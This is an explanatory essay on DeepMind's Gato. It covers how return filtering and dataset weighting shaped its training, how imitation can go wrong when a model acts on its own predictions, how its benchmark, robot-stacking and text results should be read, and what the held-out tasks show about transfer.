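In the two-button machine's mixed store of a thousand games, the expert always scores 4, so the bar is 3.2 and only perfect games pass. All 500 of the expert's games pass, along with about 31 of the lazy player's, in which the lamp happened to be green four times in a row. The lazy player made mistakes only when the lamp was red, and none of its remaining games contains a red lamp. A model that clones the remaining games therefore plays perfectly, whereas cloning the whole store gave 3 points a game.

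This is the only place where rewards enter Gato's training. It resembles imitating successful games, which matched Decision Transformer in the key-and-door task. It is also open to Branwen's objection that imitators get few examples of recovering from a bad mistake.

The filter seems to have removed most of the Atari episodes. At about 20,000 episodes per game, the 51 games in the main Atari set would have yielded about a million, but the published table lists 63,400. If the table counts only episodes that passed the filter, about 6% did. The filter apparently removed none of the BabyAI episodes, which came from a program designed to solve the levels. DeepMind had collected 100,000 episodes for each of the 46 levels, and the table lists 4.61 million in total.

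### How often Gato saw each dataset

Reed and colleagues spread the batches roughly evenly over domains and then raised the weight of some larger and better datasets by hand. Because the datasets differ enormously in size, the model went through some many times and barely touched others. Multiplying 524 billion tokens by each dataset's weight and dividing by its size gives the approximate number of passes:

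| Dataset | Produced by | Tokens | Share of batch | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari, extended set | RL agent (Muesli) | 565 million | 10.0% | 93 |
| Atari, main set | RL agent (Muesli) | 1.26 billion | 9.5% | 40 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | RL agent (Muesli) | 298 million | 1.33% | 23 |
| Block stacking, real robot | Policy trained in simulation | 980 million | 1.33% | 7 |
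| BabyAI | Hand-written program | 22.8 billion | 9.06% | 2 |
| DeepMind Lab | RL agent (IMPALA) | 194 billion | 9.35% | 0.25 |
| Control Suite, large random changes | RL agent (D4PG) | 791 billion | 3.04% | 0.02 |

The last row is the largest control dataset, with about half of all the control tokens, but Gato trained on only about 2% of it. The paper's total of 1.5 trillion control tokens is therefore the amount DeepMind had available. Gato trained on about 450 billion control tokens, counting repeats.

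The image datasets were even more uneven. OKVQA, a set of 9,000 questions about pictures, had the same weight as ALIGN, which has 1.8 billion captioned images. With five image-text pairs per sequence, the model would have processed each OKVQA question about 1,900 times and about 1% of ALIGN once.

A dataset's share of the batch also differs from its share of the loss. All 1,024 tokens in a slice of MassiveText count toward the loss, but in a slice from the robot arm only the action tokens do, about five in every 157, or about 33 per slice. The published loss sums over tokens without averaging within a slice, so control tasks supplied much less of the training signal than their 85.3% share of the batch, and text supplied more than Gato's list of tasks suggests.

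### Prompts during training

Many of the tasks give Gato similar inputs. In Meta-World, for example, the same simulated arm with the same sensors has to open a window in one task and press a button in another. To identify the task, Reed and colleagues borrowed prompting from language models, although numbering the tasks and feeding in the number would have been simpler. They began 25% of the training sequences with a piece of another episode that the same expert had produced on the same task.

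Suppose the data included both the two-button machine and a rewired version with the colours swapped, so that the correct button for a red lamp is left instead of right. The model could not identify the machine from a red lamp alone. It could if the sequence began with a few of the expert's presses, because an expert would press left under red only on the rewired machine.

Half of the prompts came from the end of an episode, and half from random points within one. The end often shows the finished task, such as a red block resting on a blue one, so it can show the model the goal. *Gato's Generalisation* calls this use of a completed task an additional novelty of the Gato paper, but notes that such methods need goals that closely resemble the ones in training.

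The remaining 75% of sequences had no prompt, so the model also had to learn to identify a task from the slice itself. This is probably easy in many domains. *Gato's Generalisation* speculates that each domain has a recognisable pattern of tokens and position marks, and that the network uses this pattern to switch between largely separate skills. Results from JAT fit that guess fairly well. Gallouédec and colleagues tested JAT without prompts and found that it could still identify its task, although it failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, possibly because it could not tell them apart.

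Prompts may also have mattered less than Gato's design suggests. Reed and colleagues tried prompts with different structures and found that performance hardly changed. They attributed this to how little of a demonstration fits into 1,024 tokens.

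## How a trained predictor acts, and where acting differs from predicting

A trained Gato takes in up to 1,024 tokens and outputs only a probability for each possible next token. To have it play a game, DeepMind ran it in a loop with a program that feeds it observations and carries out the actions chosen using those probabilities. A language model holds a conversation through much the same loop, with a user's messages in place of game screens. A model that predicts well can act badly in this loop because its context window contains its own actions, whereas every action there during training came from an expert.

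### One turn of the loop

The program starts with a demonstration, a recording of an expert doing the task well. It converts the recording into tokens and, by default, uses the first 1,024 as the prompt. In an Atari game, the game then supplies its first screen, and the program adds the screen's patches and a separator to the end of the sequence. Gato outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one token at random in proportion to them. That token is the whole action in Atari. The program decodes it into a joystick or button press and sends it to the console without a person checking it first. The game advances by one step and returns a new screen. The program appends this screen to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the game ends.

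A body with several motors needs several tokens per step. The program draws a token for the first motor and appends it before Gato outputs probabilities for the second, so each choice can depend on the ones before it. Suppose the expert controlling a two-wheeled robot avoided obstacles by turning both wheels left half the time and both right the other half. After the program draws "left" for the first wheel, Gato can give "left" a probability near 1 for the second. Once the program has a token for every motor, it converts the tokens back into torques.

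Gato's context window holds only about 46 steps of a game with small screens, at 22 tokens a step. The default prompt, a demonstration, fills the whole window, so each new step pushes out 22 tokens of it, and none is left after 47 steps. Reed and colleagues eased this limit with a technique from Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, that stores some of the network's internal results for past tokens so that later predictions can use them. They found that it helped at run time, although they had trained Gato without it.

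Gato has to compute actions in real time to control a physical robot arm, whereas a simulator can be paused until each action is ready. The block-stacking arm takes 20 commands a second, so Gato has 0.05 seconds to compute each one. To get near that speed, Reed and colleagues cut the context to a single step. They also had the model output all of an action's tokens at once, which required blanking out the action tokens in its training sequences. Even so, the 1.18-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit by about 0.01 seconds on the robot's Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, which allowed roughly 17 commands a second.

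These shortcuts have drawbacks. A program that draws all the tokens at once cannot match one motor's choice to another's, so the two-wheeled robot would turn its wheels in opposite directions half the time. A one-step context also leaves no room for a demonstration. The arm could work without a demonstration because every stacking episode in Gato's original training data had the same goal.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

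*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind paper that appeared seven months before Gato, described how even a perfect predictor can go wrong once it acts. Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, who co-wrote it, went on to lead and oversee the Gato project.

The two-button machine and its rewired version can illustrate the problem. The machines look identical, each is equally likely, and the expert knows which one it is and always presses the correct button. When the lamp is red, an observer who doesn't know should give each press a probability of ½. If the expert then presses right, the observer can infer that the machine is the standard one and that the press will earn a point:

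P(point | right) = P(point | standard, right) · P(standard | right) + P(point | rewired, right) · P(rewired | right) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

Now let the model press the button. It has no information about the wiring, so it presses right with probability ½. Its press reveals nothing about the wiring either, and the two machines remain equally likely:

P(point | do(right)) = P(point | standard, right) · P(standard) + P(point | rewired, right) · P(rewired) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

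In the mathematics of causation, do(right) means that someone pressed right without the knowledge that normally lies behind that press. Statisticians call this *intervening*, as opposed to *conditioning* on the press, which treats it as evidence of that knowledge.

A model trained on the expert's games learns to condition on each press as evidence of the wiring, because an expert who knew the wiring made every press in those games. At run time, the model's own right press under a red lamp looks exactly like an expert's press on the standard machine, so the model keeps playing as if the machine were standard. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. The model scores 4 if the machine is standard and 0 if it isn't, for an average of 2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

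Gato's sequences leave out rewards, so on this machine nothing in the context window would show that the first press was wrong. If the points were included, a player that treated its presses as interventions would learn the wiring from the first result. It would average half a point on the first press and score a full point on each of the other three, for an average total of 3.5.

A model that conditions on its own actions can draw the wrong conclusion even after seeing the results. Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls arm 3, conditioning multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one. A payout then triples the odds and a loss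 divides them by 3, so a losing pull still doubles the odds that arm 3 is best. Intervening leaves out the factor of 6, so a loss lowers the odds, as it should.

Each method has three runs of 20 pulls. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of them it pulled the same bad arm 19 times for five payouts. With intervening, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the pattern.

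The error comes from using predictions of an expert as actions, so more training data would not help. Conditioning is the correct way to predict an expert, and a model that minimized its training loss would learn to do exactly that.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, expect the delusion to be small when the surroundings reveal the hidden fact and large when the evidence comes mainly from the expert's choices. They give the example of drivers who hear a forecast of ice and slow down. A driving model trained on their trips doesn't receive the forecast. If it happens to be driving fast, it may keep going as though its own speed were evidence that the road is clear. Most of Gato's tasks probably carry little risk of this. A screen from Pong, for example, shows that the game is Pong, whatever Gato has just done.

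The risk is greater in domains such as Meta-World, where the tasks look alike. Reed and colleagues warn that Gato's own actions could lead it to solve the wrong task there, and they offer the demonstration prompt as a remedy. If the prompt shows an expert pressing the right-hand button when the lamp is red, it establishes the wiring before the model presses anything. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer, because the model's own presses add no evidence about the wiring.

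A demonstration can only provide information about features it shares with the current episode. In BabyAI, the expert program had information about each level that the model doesn't get, and a recording from one level doesn't show where an object is in another. A model that copies the program could enter a room at random and then act as though the object had to be there.

Decision Transformer's target return can cause a similar error. In the recorded games that reached the target, some hidden fact may have favoured the player. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a target is an action and gives no evidence about the task.

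They propose a more general fix called *counterfactual teaching*. The model plays the game, sampling its own action at each step. An expert who knows the wiring then reveals the correct press, and training penalises the model more heavily the lower the probability it gave that press. The game continues from the model's press rather than the expert's. Because the model's first presses are unrelated to the wiring, they don't help predict the expert's presses, and the model learns to ignore them.

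Recorded games cannot replace the live expert, because if the model presses left where the recorded expert pressed right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that starts with left doesn't solve this, because it may come from the other machine. Reed and colleagues left counterfactual teaching for future work. It may have been more practical for Gato than for a language model, since most of Gato's experts were programs that DeepMind could in principle have run again.

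Vuorio and colleagues avoided questioning the expert by letting the imitator explore, training a second network to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, and then training the policy to use that inference. Their method did better than plain cloning in several simulated tasks. It still needs access to the environment during training, whereas Gato was trained only on recorded data.

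### Small mistakes over long episodes

A cloned policy can also fail when the expert has no secret knowledge. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly small mistakes can add up. Suppose that in the situations an expert gets into, the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε. In an episode of T steps, the chance that it makes its first mistake at any particular step is at most ε. That mistake may take it into a situation that the recordings never covered. In the worst case it does everything wrong from then on, which costs at most T steps. Adding up the T chances gives

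extra cost ≤ T · ε · T = T²ε

where the most a single step can cost is 1.

Gato's stacking episodes last 400 steps. A policy with an error rate of one in a thousand on the expert's recordings would make 0.4 mistakes per episode on average when tested on them. Under the bound, the same policy could take up to 160 bad steps when it controls the arm. This is the worst case, and some tasks reach it. On the two-button machine, however, a wrong press loses one point and the next lamp lights up as usual, so the number of points lost grows only in proportion to T.

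*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). DAgger trains a policy on the expert's recordings, runs it, and has the expert label every situation the policy reached with the correct action. It adds these labels to the data, trains again and repeats. The policy therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which Branwen noted are missing from expert recordings. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

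In both DAgger and counterfactual teaching, an expert corrects the model as it acts. DAgger fills gaps in the data, so it becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert, while counterfactual teaching corrects a bias that remains even if the prediction is perfect.

For years, researchers took the T² bound as the main theoretical argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that it was often too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the logarithmic penalty that language models and Gato use. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

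J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where J is the average return, R is the highest possible return, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of recorded episodes. The length of the episode does not appear. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the length, so the bound grows in proportion to T but not to T².

Their proof uses whole episodes instead of single steps. In one game, the expert plays while the clone only predicts its moves. In the other, the clone plays while the expert only says what it would have done. The two games are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whoever is playing, and a disagreement can lower the total reward by at most R. The remaining question is how quickly that chance falls as the data grow. When one set of weights handles every step, a longer episode gives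 those weights more examples to learn from, which can make up for the extra chances of error.

Foster and colleagues tested whether a clone falls further short of its expert as episodes get longer. The shortfall did not grow significantly with length for a simulated walking body or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow on a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex expert.

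The theorem has conditions that Gato probably doesn't meet. Some setting of the clone's weights must reproduce the expert exactly, which Foster and colleagues ensured by giving the clone the expert's network design. Gato had to copy hundreds of experts, many with different network designs, and some used information that Gato didn't receive. The favourable result also requires a consistent expert. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, the number of episodes needed may again grow with the square of their length, and even a live expert does not help in general.

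*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) provides some evidence that an imperfect match between clone and expert matters in practice. It covers simulated bodies whose controller receives only part of the relevant information. Cloning was competitive on a walker but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog, and its shortfall depended strongly on episode length. DAgger did best on every body. The researchers suggest that compounding errors may stem more fundamentally from the clone's inability to represent the expert than from a shortage of data.

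Continuous actions are a further difficulty. Foster and colleagues' theory works best when a clone can match the expert's action exactly, as it can with a button press, but a predicted torque will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the body settles on its own after a disturbance. They construct two systems that are indistinguishable in the expert's recordings, but the corrections that steady one unsettle the other. A clone that approximates the expert's behaviour will therefore destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

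That proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation with one action plus, at most, a fixed amount of noise. Gato's game-playing setup differs because it uses a history and can assign any probabilities to its 1,024 bins. The robot version, with its one-step context, is closer to the proof's case. Bins also introduce a rounding error, which in Gato can reach about 0.001 even if the model picks the right bin. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding error adds to the error from limited data, and that in general the performance lost to both grows at least in proportion to episode length.

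Robot builders now often reduce compounding errors by *action chunking*, in which the model predicts several actions and the robot carries them all out before the model runs again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares worst cases. For a policy that chooses one action at a time, an error can grow as 2ᵀ. For chunks of k actions that the model has learned well, the bound is on the order of

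(k + 1)^(T/k)

Choosing actions in chunks reduces the growth factor over 20 steps from about a million to about 3,000 with chunks of four, and to 121 with chunks of ten. A policy that picks one action at a time based on an older observation gets the same theoretical benefit, so the gain seems to come from making actions depend less on the model's latest mistakes.

Chunking makes a robot slower to react, since it doesn't use new observations until the chunk ends. An alternative is to train on more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough and the expert corrects disturbances. Gato's data had some of this variety, because DeepMind recorded many of the experts while they were still learning. But filtering out episodes with low returns would have removed many of the worst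 mistakes, along with any recoveries from them.

### Low loss and a motionless arm

According to Gato's model card, a summary of the model's uses and limits, *validation loss* did not correlate well with return on the held-out tasks. Validation loss is the prediction penalty on recordings that the model did not train on. Reed and colleagues left the figure out of the card for this reason, though they give no numbers to show how weak the correlation was. A strong correlation would save developers a lot of work, because they could tell how well a policy acts without running it.

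A policy with a higher loss can still earn a higher return, even on the two-button machine, where mistakes don't compound. Suppose one policy gives the correct button a probability of 0.6 under both colours. Its average penalty is 0.51, and it scores 2.4 points a game. Another gives the correct button a probability of 0.99 under green but only 0.3 under red. Its average penalty is higher, at 0.61, but it scores about 2.6. This can happen because the logarithmic penalty rises steeply as the probability of the correct action approaches zero, while the score depends only on how often the policy presses the correct button.

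*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) measured the mismatch between predicting and acting on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and ran 82 versions a total of 930 times. Because the policies used different losses, Cowling compared them by how far their predicted actions were from those in 25 held-out demonstrations.

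Within each kind of policy, versions with lower errors tended to succeed more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, lower error did not indicate better performance. When Cowling compared different kinds of policy, those with lower errors generally did worse. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

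In 96% of its attempts, that policy never moved the arm from its starting position. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved the arm, so many early frames showed a resting arm, for which "stay" was usually the correct next action. When the policy controls the arm, staying at rest leads to another resting frame, and the policy can repeat the same prediction until time runs out. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the person always eventually moved the arm.

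Cowling then cut the pauses from the training data. In matched versions of the policy, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the validation figures had not indicated that it would.

The reversal between kinds of policy comes partly from how Cowling measured errors, because some policies had to predict further ahead than others. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly, since both predicted 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost the same, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Prediction error was therefore a reasonable guide to how well the policies carried out the task once they started, but not to whether they would start.

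Cowling's study covers one task on one arm, with policies that are newer than Gato and produce continuous actions, but it shows in detail how the mismatch that Reed and colleagues reported can arise. It also bears on the safety argument about predictors. A good record of predicting an expert is weak evidence of what a system will do when a machine carries out its predictions, because the test data leave out situations that only the system's own actions would create. Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and averaged the scores.

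## What Gato scored on games, simulations, a robot arm and text

Those averages produced the figure most often quoted about Gato. On over 450 of its 604 tasks, the model reached more than half of the expert score, without any fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues set the scale separately for each task, so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%:

expert score = 100 · (Gato's return − random return) / (expert's return − random return)

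On the two-button machine, tossing a coin earns 2 points a game and the expert earns 4, so a policy that earns 3 has an expert score of 50%, even though it presses the wrong button one time in four. A task on which Gato scored 51% counts toward the 450 just as much as one it performed perfectly.

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on 450 tasks, and most of the experts were RL agents. It matched its experts on nearly 200 tasks, most of them in simulated 3D worlds, according to the non-technical explainer *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*. Some newspapers exaggerated these results. Malay Mail (2022), for example, reported that Gato could outperform human experts in 450 tasks.

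The eight text and image datasets in the total have no expert score. Leaving them out raises the share of tasks above the halfway mark only from about 75% to 76%. The mix of control tasks affects that share much more.

### How one maze world shapes the count

Gato's average scores in six of its domains show how uneven it was:

| Domain | Tasks | What Gato has to do | Average expert score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
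| BabyAI | 46 | Follow written instructions in a grid world | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | Move through 3D mazes, seen in first person | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 45 | Handle objects with a simulated arm | 87.0% |
| Sokoban | 1 | Push boxes onto targets | 68.0% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | Play video games from the screen | 30.9% |
| Control Suite from pixels | 28 | Move simulated bodies, using camera images | 26.3% |

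DeepMind Lab supplies 42% of the tasks and has the second-highest average, so it contributes heavily to the headline result. DeepMind trained one agent on 18 levels whose mazes change with every episode, then recorded it on those levels and on 237 hand-made ones. Reed and colleagues write that the hand-made levels use "almost the same map", with differences mainly in features such as wall colours and lighting.

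That phrase could mean that the 237 levels share one map, or that each level keeps its own map from one episode to the next. The second reading seems likelier, since DeepMind designed the levels to test different skills, such as climbing stairs and using tools. If the levels share one map, the count includes nearly the same task more than two hundred times. Merging them into one would leave about 368 tasks, and if Gato passed the halfway mark on all of the merged levels, its successes would fall to about 215, or 58%. If each level keeps its own map, the levels are separate tasks but easy to copy, because a route that works in one recording will work in the next.

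The expert was also easier to match on DeepMind Lab, because the recorded agent had trained on the 18 changing levels but not on the 237 fixed ones. On most levels, then, an expert score of 100% means doing as well as an agent that had not trained on them.

BabyAI and Meta-World have another 91 tasks between them, and most of these add to the count. Gato scored above 80% on nearly all the BabyAI levels and above 50% on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks. These are good results for a model trained on so many other tasks, though models built for a single task could match or beat them. On BossLevel, a BabyAI level that combines the skills of the others, Gato scored 75%. Two earlier models had scored 77% and 90%, but they were trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations, ten times as many as Gato had. *Gato's Generalisation* objects that the Gato paper's main text introduces BossLevel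 as the most difficult level, while a footnote mentions that Gato scored lower on others.

Gato's lowest average in the table, 26.3%, came from Control Suite tasks in which it worked from camera images. When it received joint angles and other sensor readings from the same kinds of bodies, it scored above 50% on 21 of 30 tasks and above 80% on 18. The use of images can't fully explain the low average, because Gato also worked from images in DeepMind Lab and scored higher there. But balancing and running require precise torques at every step, and estimating a limb's position and speed from small images makes slight errors more likely, while a slightly wrong turn in a maze is usually easy to correct.

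### Atari with and without the other tasks

Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 main Atari games, and scored more than twice the human average on 11. Its average expert score could still be only 30.9% because the RL agents that produced the data were far better than people at many games. Suppose random play earns 0 points in some game, an average person earns 100 and the expert earns 1,000. A model that earns 250 has beaten the person, but its expert score is 25%.

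Reed and colleagues also trained a network with Gato's design and 1.18 billion parameters on the 51 Atari games alone. This specialist beat the average human on 44 games. In the other seven, the recorded experts had also scored below the human average, so the specialist reached human level wherever its data contained human-level play. Behaviour cloning with Gato's tokens and transformer was therefore good enough for Atari. When trained on all of Gato's other tasks as well, the same network reached human level on 21 fewer games.

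One possible reason is limited *capacity*. A network has a fixed number of weights, and those it uses for box-pushing and web text are unavailable for Breakout. Another is *interference*. Each training step adjusts shared weights to reduce the loss on a mixed batch, and an adjustment that helps with a robot arm may worsen the predictions for a video game. The two are hard to tell apart because tasks are more likely to interfere with one another when a network has little capacity to keep them separate.

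Playing Atari games alone does not seem to need a billion parameters. Lee and colleagues' Multi-Game Decision Transformer passed human level on average at a sixth of Gato's size. *Gato's Generalisation* makes a similar comparison with DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent from the previous decade, whose networks had little more than a million parameters each. Separate DQN networks for all 51 games would total less than a tenth of Gato's parameters, although DQN did not reach human level on every game.

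The amount of Atari training may also explain part of the gap. The specialist trained only on Atari, while Atari games made up about a fifth of Gato's batches. At 22 tokens a step, that comes to fewer than 5 billion game steps, counting repeats. Lee and colleagues describe a training run of about 82 billion game frames. It is unclear how much more repetition would have helped Gato, which had already gone through its main Atari set some 40 times, but the two models differ in the amount of Atari training as well as in the number of competing tasks.

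Reed and colleagues instead write that the specialist's lead "suggests that scaling Gato may result in even better performance". *Gato's Generalisation* lists this sentence among its examples of motivated reasoning, and the inference is weak. Both networks were the same size, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the other tasks but doesn't directly test the effect of adding parameters. It supports scaling only if we assume that capacity was the problem. DeepMind's comparison of three sizes of Gato is more direct evidence for scaling, because the larger models did better. Reed and colleagues also suggest training with offline RL instead of pure imitation, a remedy unrelated to model size.

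A second specialist came close to mastering Meta-World when it had nothing else to learn. It used the smallest version of the network, with 79 million parameters, one-fifteenth of Gato's size, and learned all 50 tasks from agents that DeepMind had trained on one task each. It succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts on average, which Reed and colleagues believed was the first near-perfect result on the full set. This success rate can't be compared directly with Gato's 87.0%, which is relative to an expert's performance. But the specialist had harder conditions, because Gato also received information from the physics simulator that the standard version of the benchmark withholds.

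### Stacking blocks with a real arm

The robot results compare Gato with a specialist on equal terms, since both controlled a real arm and had learned by imitating successful runs. The tests come from a stacking benchmark that Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) designed in *Beyond Pick-and-Place* so that simply picking up one block and putting it on another would often fail. The arm has 20 seconds to stack the red object on the blue one, and the stack must still be standing when time runs out.

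There are five groups of three objects, each with its own difficulty. In the first, the red object has slanted sides, and the gripper slips if it closes on them. In the second, the blue object may lie with a sloped face up, and the arm then has to use the red object to tip it over.

The benchmark has two versions. In *Skill Mastery*, the model trains on the same five groups that it will have to stack. In *Skill Generalization*, it trains on other shapes and meets the five test groups for the first time on the real arm. The baseline is a policy called BC-IMP. Lee, Devin and colleagues made it by running a policy trained in simulation on real arms, keeping only the runs that ended with a stack, and cloning those. The standard procedure is 200 attempts with each group, or 1,000 for each policy. The success rates were:

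| Object group and its main difficulty | Gato, new shapes | BC-IMP, new shapes | Gato, familiar shapes | BC-IMP, familiar shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: gripping slanted sides | 24.5% | 23% | 58% | 75.6% |
| 2: tipping over the lower object | 33% | 39.3% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| 3: balancing a long object on a slanted one | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% | 70.8% |
| 4: lining up two rectangular blocks | 76.5% | 77.5% | 89% | 87.8% |
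| 5: stopping a near-cylinder from rolling off | 66.5% | 66% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Average | 50.2% | 49% | 75.6% | 74.6% |

On average the two are level. With 1,000 attempts each, chance could easily produce a difference of one or two percentage points. They differ more on individual groups. With familiar shapes, Gato was about 17 points better at placing the near-cylinder and about 18 points worse with the slanted sides, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

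This comparison has two limits. Reed and colleagues ran the Skill Mastery test with an earlier version of Gato's architecture, so the last pair of columns describes a slightly different model from the rest of the paper. Lee, Devin and colleagues also tried an alternative to BC-IMP, an offline RL method that gives more weight to recorded actions with better estimated results, and they report that offline RL on real-robot data could improve a policy trained in simulation. Gato equalled BC-IMP, which also learned by copying successful runs, but this doesn't show that Gato was the best stacking policy of 2022.

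Matching the policy trained only to stack blocks was still the most impressive of Gato's results. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers had already trained single networks to play several Atari games, both by trial and error and by distillation. Those networks dealt with only one kind of screen and one kind of controller. Gato had to use the same weights for games, written instructions, photographs, simulated bodies with different numbers of joints, and a physical arm, whose mistakes could not be undone by resetting a simulator. It was not obvious beforehand that an ordinary transformer could learn all of this from one mixed stream of data and still stack blocks as well as the specialist. *Gato's Generalisation* rejects the word "generalist" but accepts that Gato is a "multi-purpose" model. That seems a fair description of what these scores establish, since they all come from kinds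 of task on which Gato had trained.

### Captions and conversation

Reed and colleagues call Gato's abilities with text and images "rudimentary". They published samples but no scores, so these abilities can't be compared numerically with those of a language model or a captioning system.

The captions are the more informative samples, because the researchers took the first few held-out images from a standard collection and printed the first three captions Gato produced for each. Most captions identify the general scene, such as a baseball game or a man in a suit, but the details are less reliable. For one photograph of a man holding up food, the three captions variously mention a plate of food, a banana and a slice of cake, so at least two are probably wrong about what he is holding.

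The conversations were hand-picked, but they still contain plain mistakes. In *Apparently I'm gullible when it comes to AIs*, Jed Hartman (2022) found confident falsehoods in at least half of them. Gato gives Marseille as the capital of France, then lists Herbie Hancock and John Coltrane, both Americans, among the city's famous jazz musicians. It describes a J. G. Ballard novel that Hartman could find no trace of, and it attributes the name of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, to a roof tile at the University of Maryland. AI Business notes in *DeepMind's Gato* that the model correctly gives Paris as the capital in another sample.

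The paper calls the replies "often superficial or factually incorrect" and predicts that a larger model would do better. The errors are unsurprising given Gato's size and training. Its main text collection supplied about 35 billion of its training tokens, while the far larger GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion. Much better models for captioning and conversation already existed in May 2022, including Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model for images and text that DeepMind had published two weeks before Gato.

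Hartman was more interested in his own reaction. He is normally a suspicious reader, but he expected facts because a person was asking questions and a machine was answering, and he didn't begin to doubt what he was reading until he reached the roof tile. DeepMind's announcement had shown the same conversations without the paper's warning.

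## Did training on everything help? Transfer and the charge of mere distillation

Gato reached human level in 21 fewer Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on those games. Training on the other tasks could still have been worthwhile if it made new tasks quicker to learn. Reed and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting a generalist, because every change of hardware in a robotics lab means collecting new data and training again, and a model that could adapt to new hardware from a few examples would save a lot of work.

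*Transfer* is the gain on one task that comes from training on others, and it can be negative. Suppose a model has played thousands of games on the two-button machine and then moves to the rewired version. It has already learned that the lamp's colour matters and that it can only press left or right, which helps. But it has also learned to press what is now the wrong button for each colour. After five games on the new machine, it may be ahead of a beginner or behind, depending on whether the useful learning outweighs the harmful.

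Two measurements of transfer are easy to confuse. Let S be a model's score on a new task after fine-tuning on a fixed set of demonstrations, and call the training that came before *pretraining*. Then

gain from pretraining = S(all data) − S(no pretraining)

gain from breadth = S(all data) − S(related tasks only)

Pretraining could greatly improve a model's control of a robot arm even if all of the improvement came from earlier recordings of robot arms. The test of whether Atari games and web pages helped is how much more the model improves when pretraining includes them too.

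### Four tasks kept out of training

To test transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, one from each of four domains. In the Control Suite task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. In the Meta-World task, a simulated arm has to fit a part onto a peg. The DeepMind Lab task is to collect green apples before gold ones, and the Atari task is the game Boxing.

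*A Generalist Agent* compares four starting points for learning each held-out task: a model pretrained on all the remaining data, one pretrained only on data from the same domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random weights. Each new mix of data required pretraining another model, so DeepMind used the 364-million-parameter version of Gato to save computing time.

For fine-tuning, the researchers kept the 2,000 best episodes of each task and, three times per task, drew sets of 1,000, 100, 10, 5, 3 and 1 from them, each a subset of the one before. They tested the model every 100 steps, averaged the scores over 50 runs and reported the highest average it reached. This somewhat overstates the results for every starting point, because anyone fine-tuning a real system would have to keep testing it to know when to stop. According to Gato's model card, validation loss is a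 poor substitute for such tests.

| Held-out task | Best starting point | Effect of pretraining on text and images alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart and pole | All data, followed by same domain | None |
| Assembly | All data, slightly ahead of same domain | Harmful |
| Apples in order | Same domain, with no further gain from other data | Helpful |
| Boxing | No pretraining | Harmful |

Broad pretraining therefore helped on two of the four tasks, the cart and pole and the assembly task, neither of which involves camera images. Its advantage on the assembly task was small but held at every number of demonstrations tested. Pretraining on text and images alone did not help with the cart and pole, so the extra gain there probably came from data on other simulated bodies and games.

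The apple task left little room for broader training to help, because pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone already brought the model close to the maximum reward of 19. Pretraining on text and images did work better than starting from random weights. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because the mazes, although simulated, look fairly natural. A network that has learned to caption photographs may already pick out objects and surfaces in the mazes.

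Every kind of pretraining made the model worse at Boxing, including pretraining on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the game's images, which look very different from the rest of the data. They may be right, but they held out only one Atari game, so we can't tell whether Boxing is unusual or Atari games in general transfer badly.

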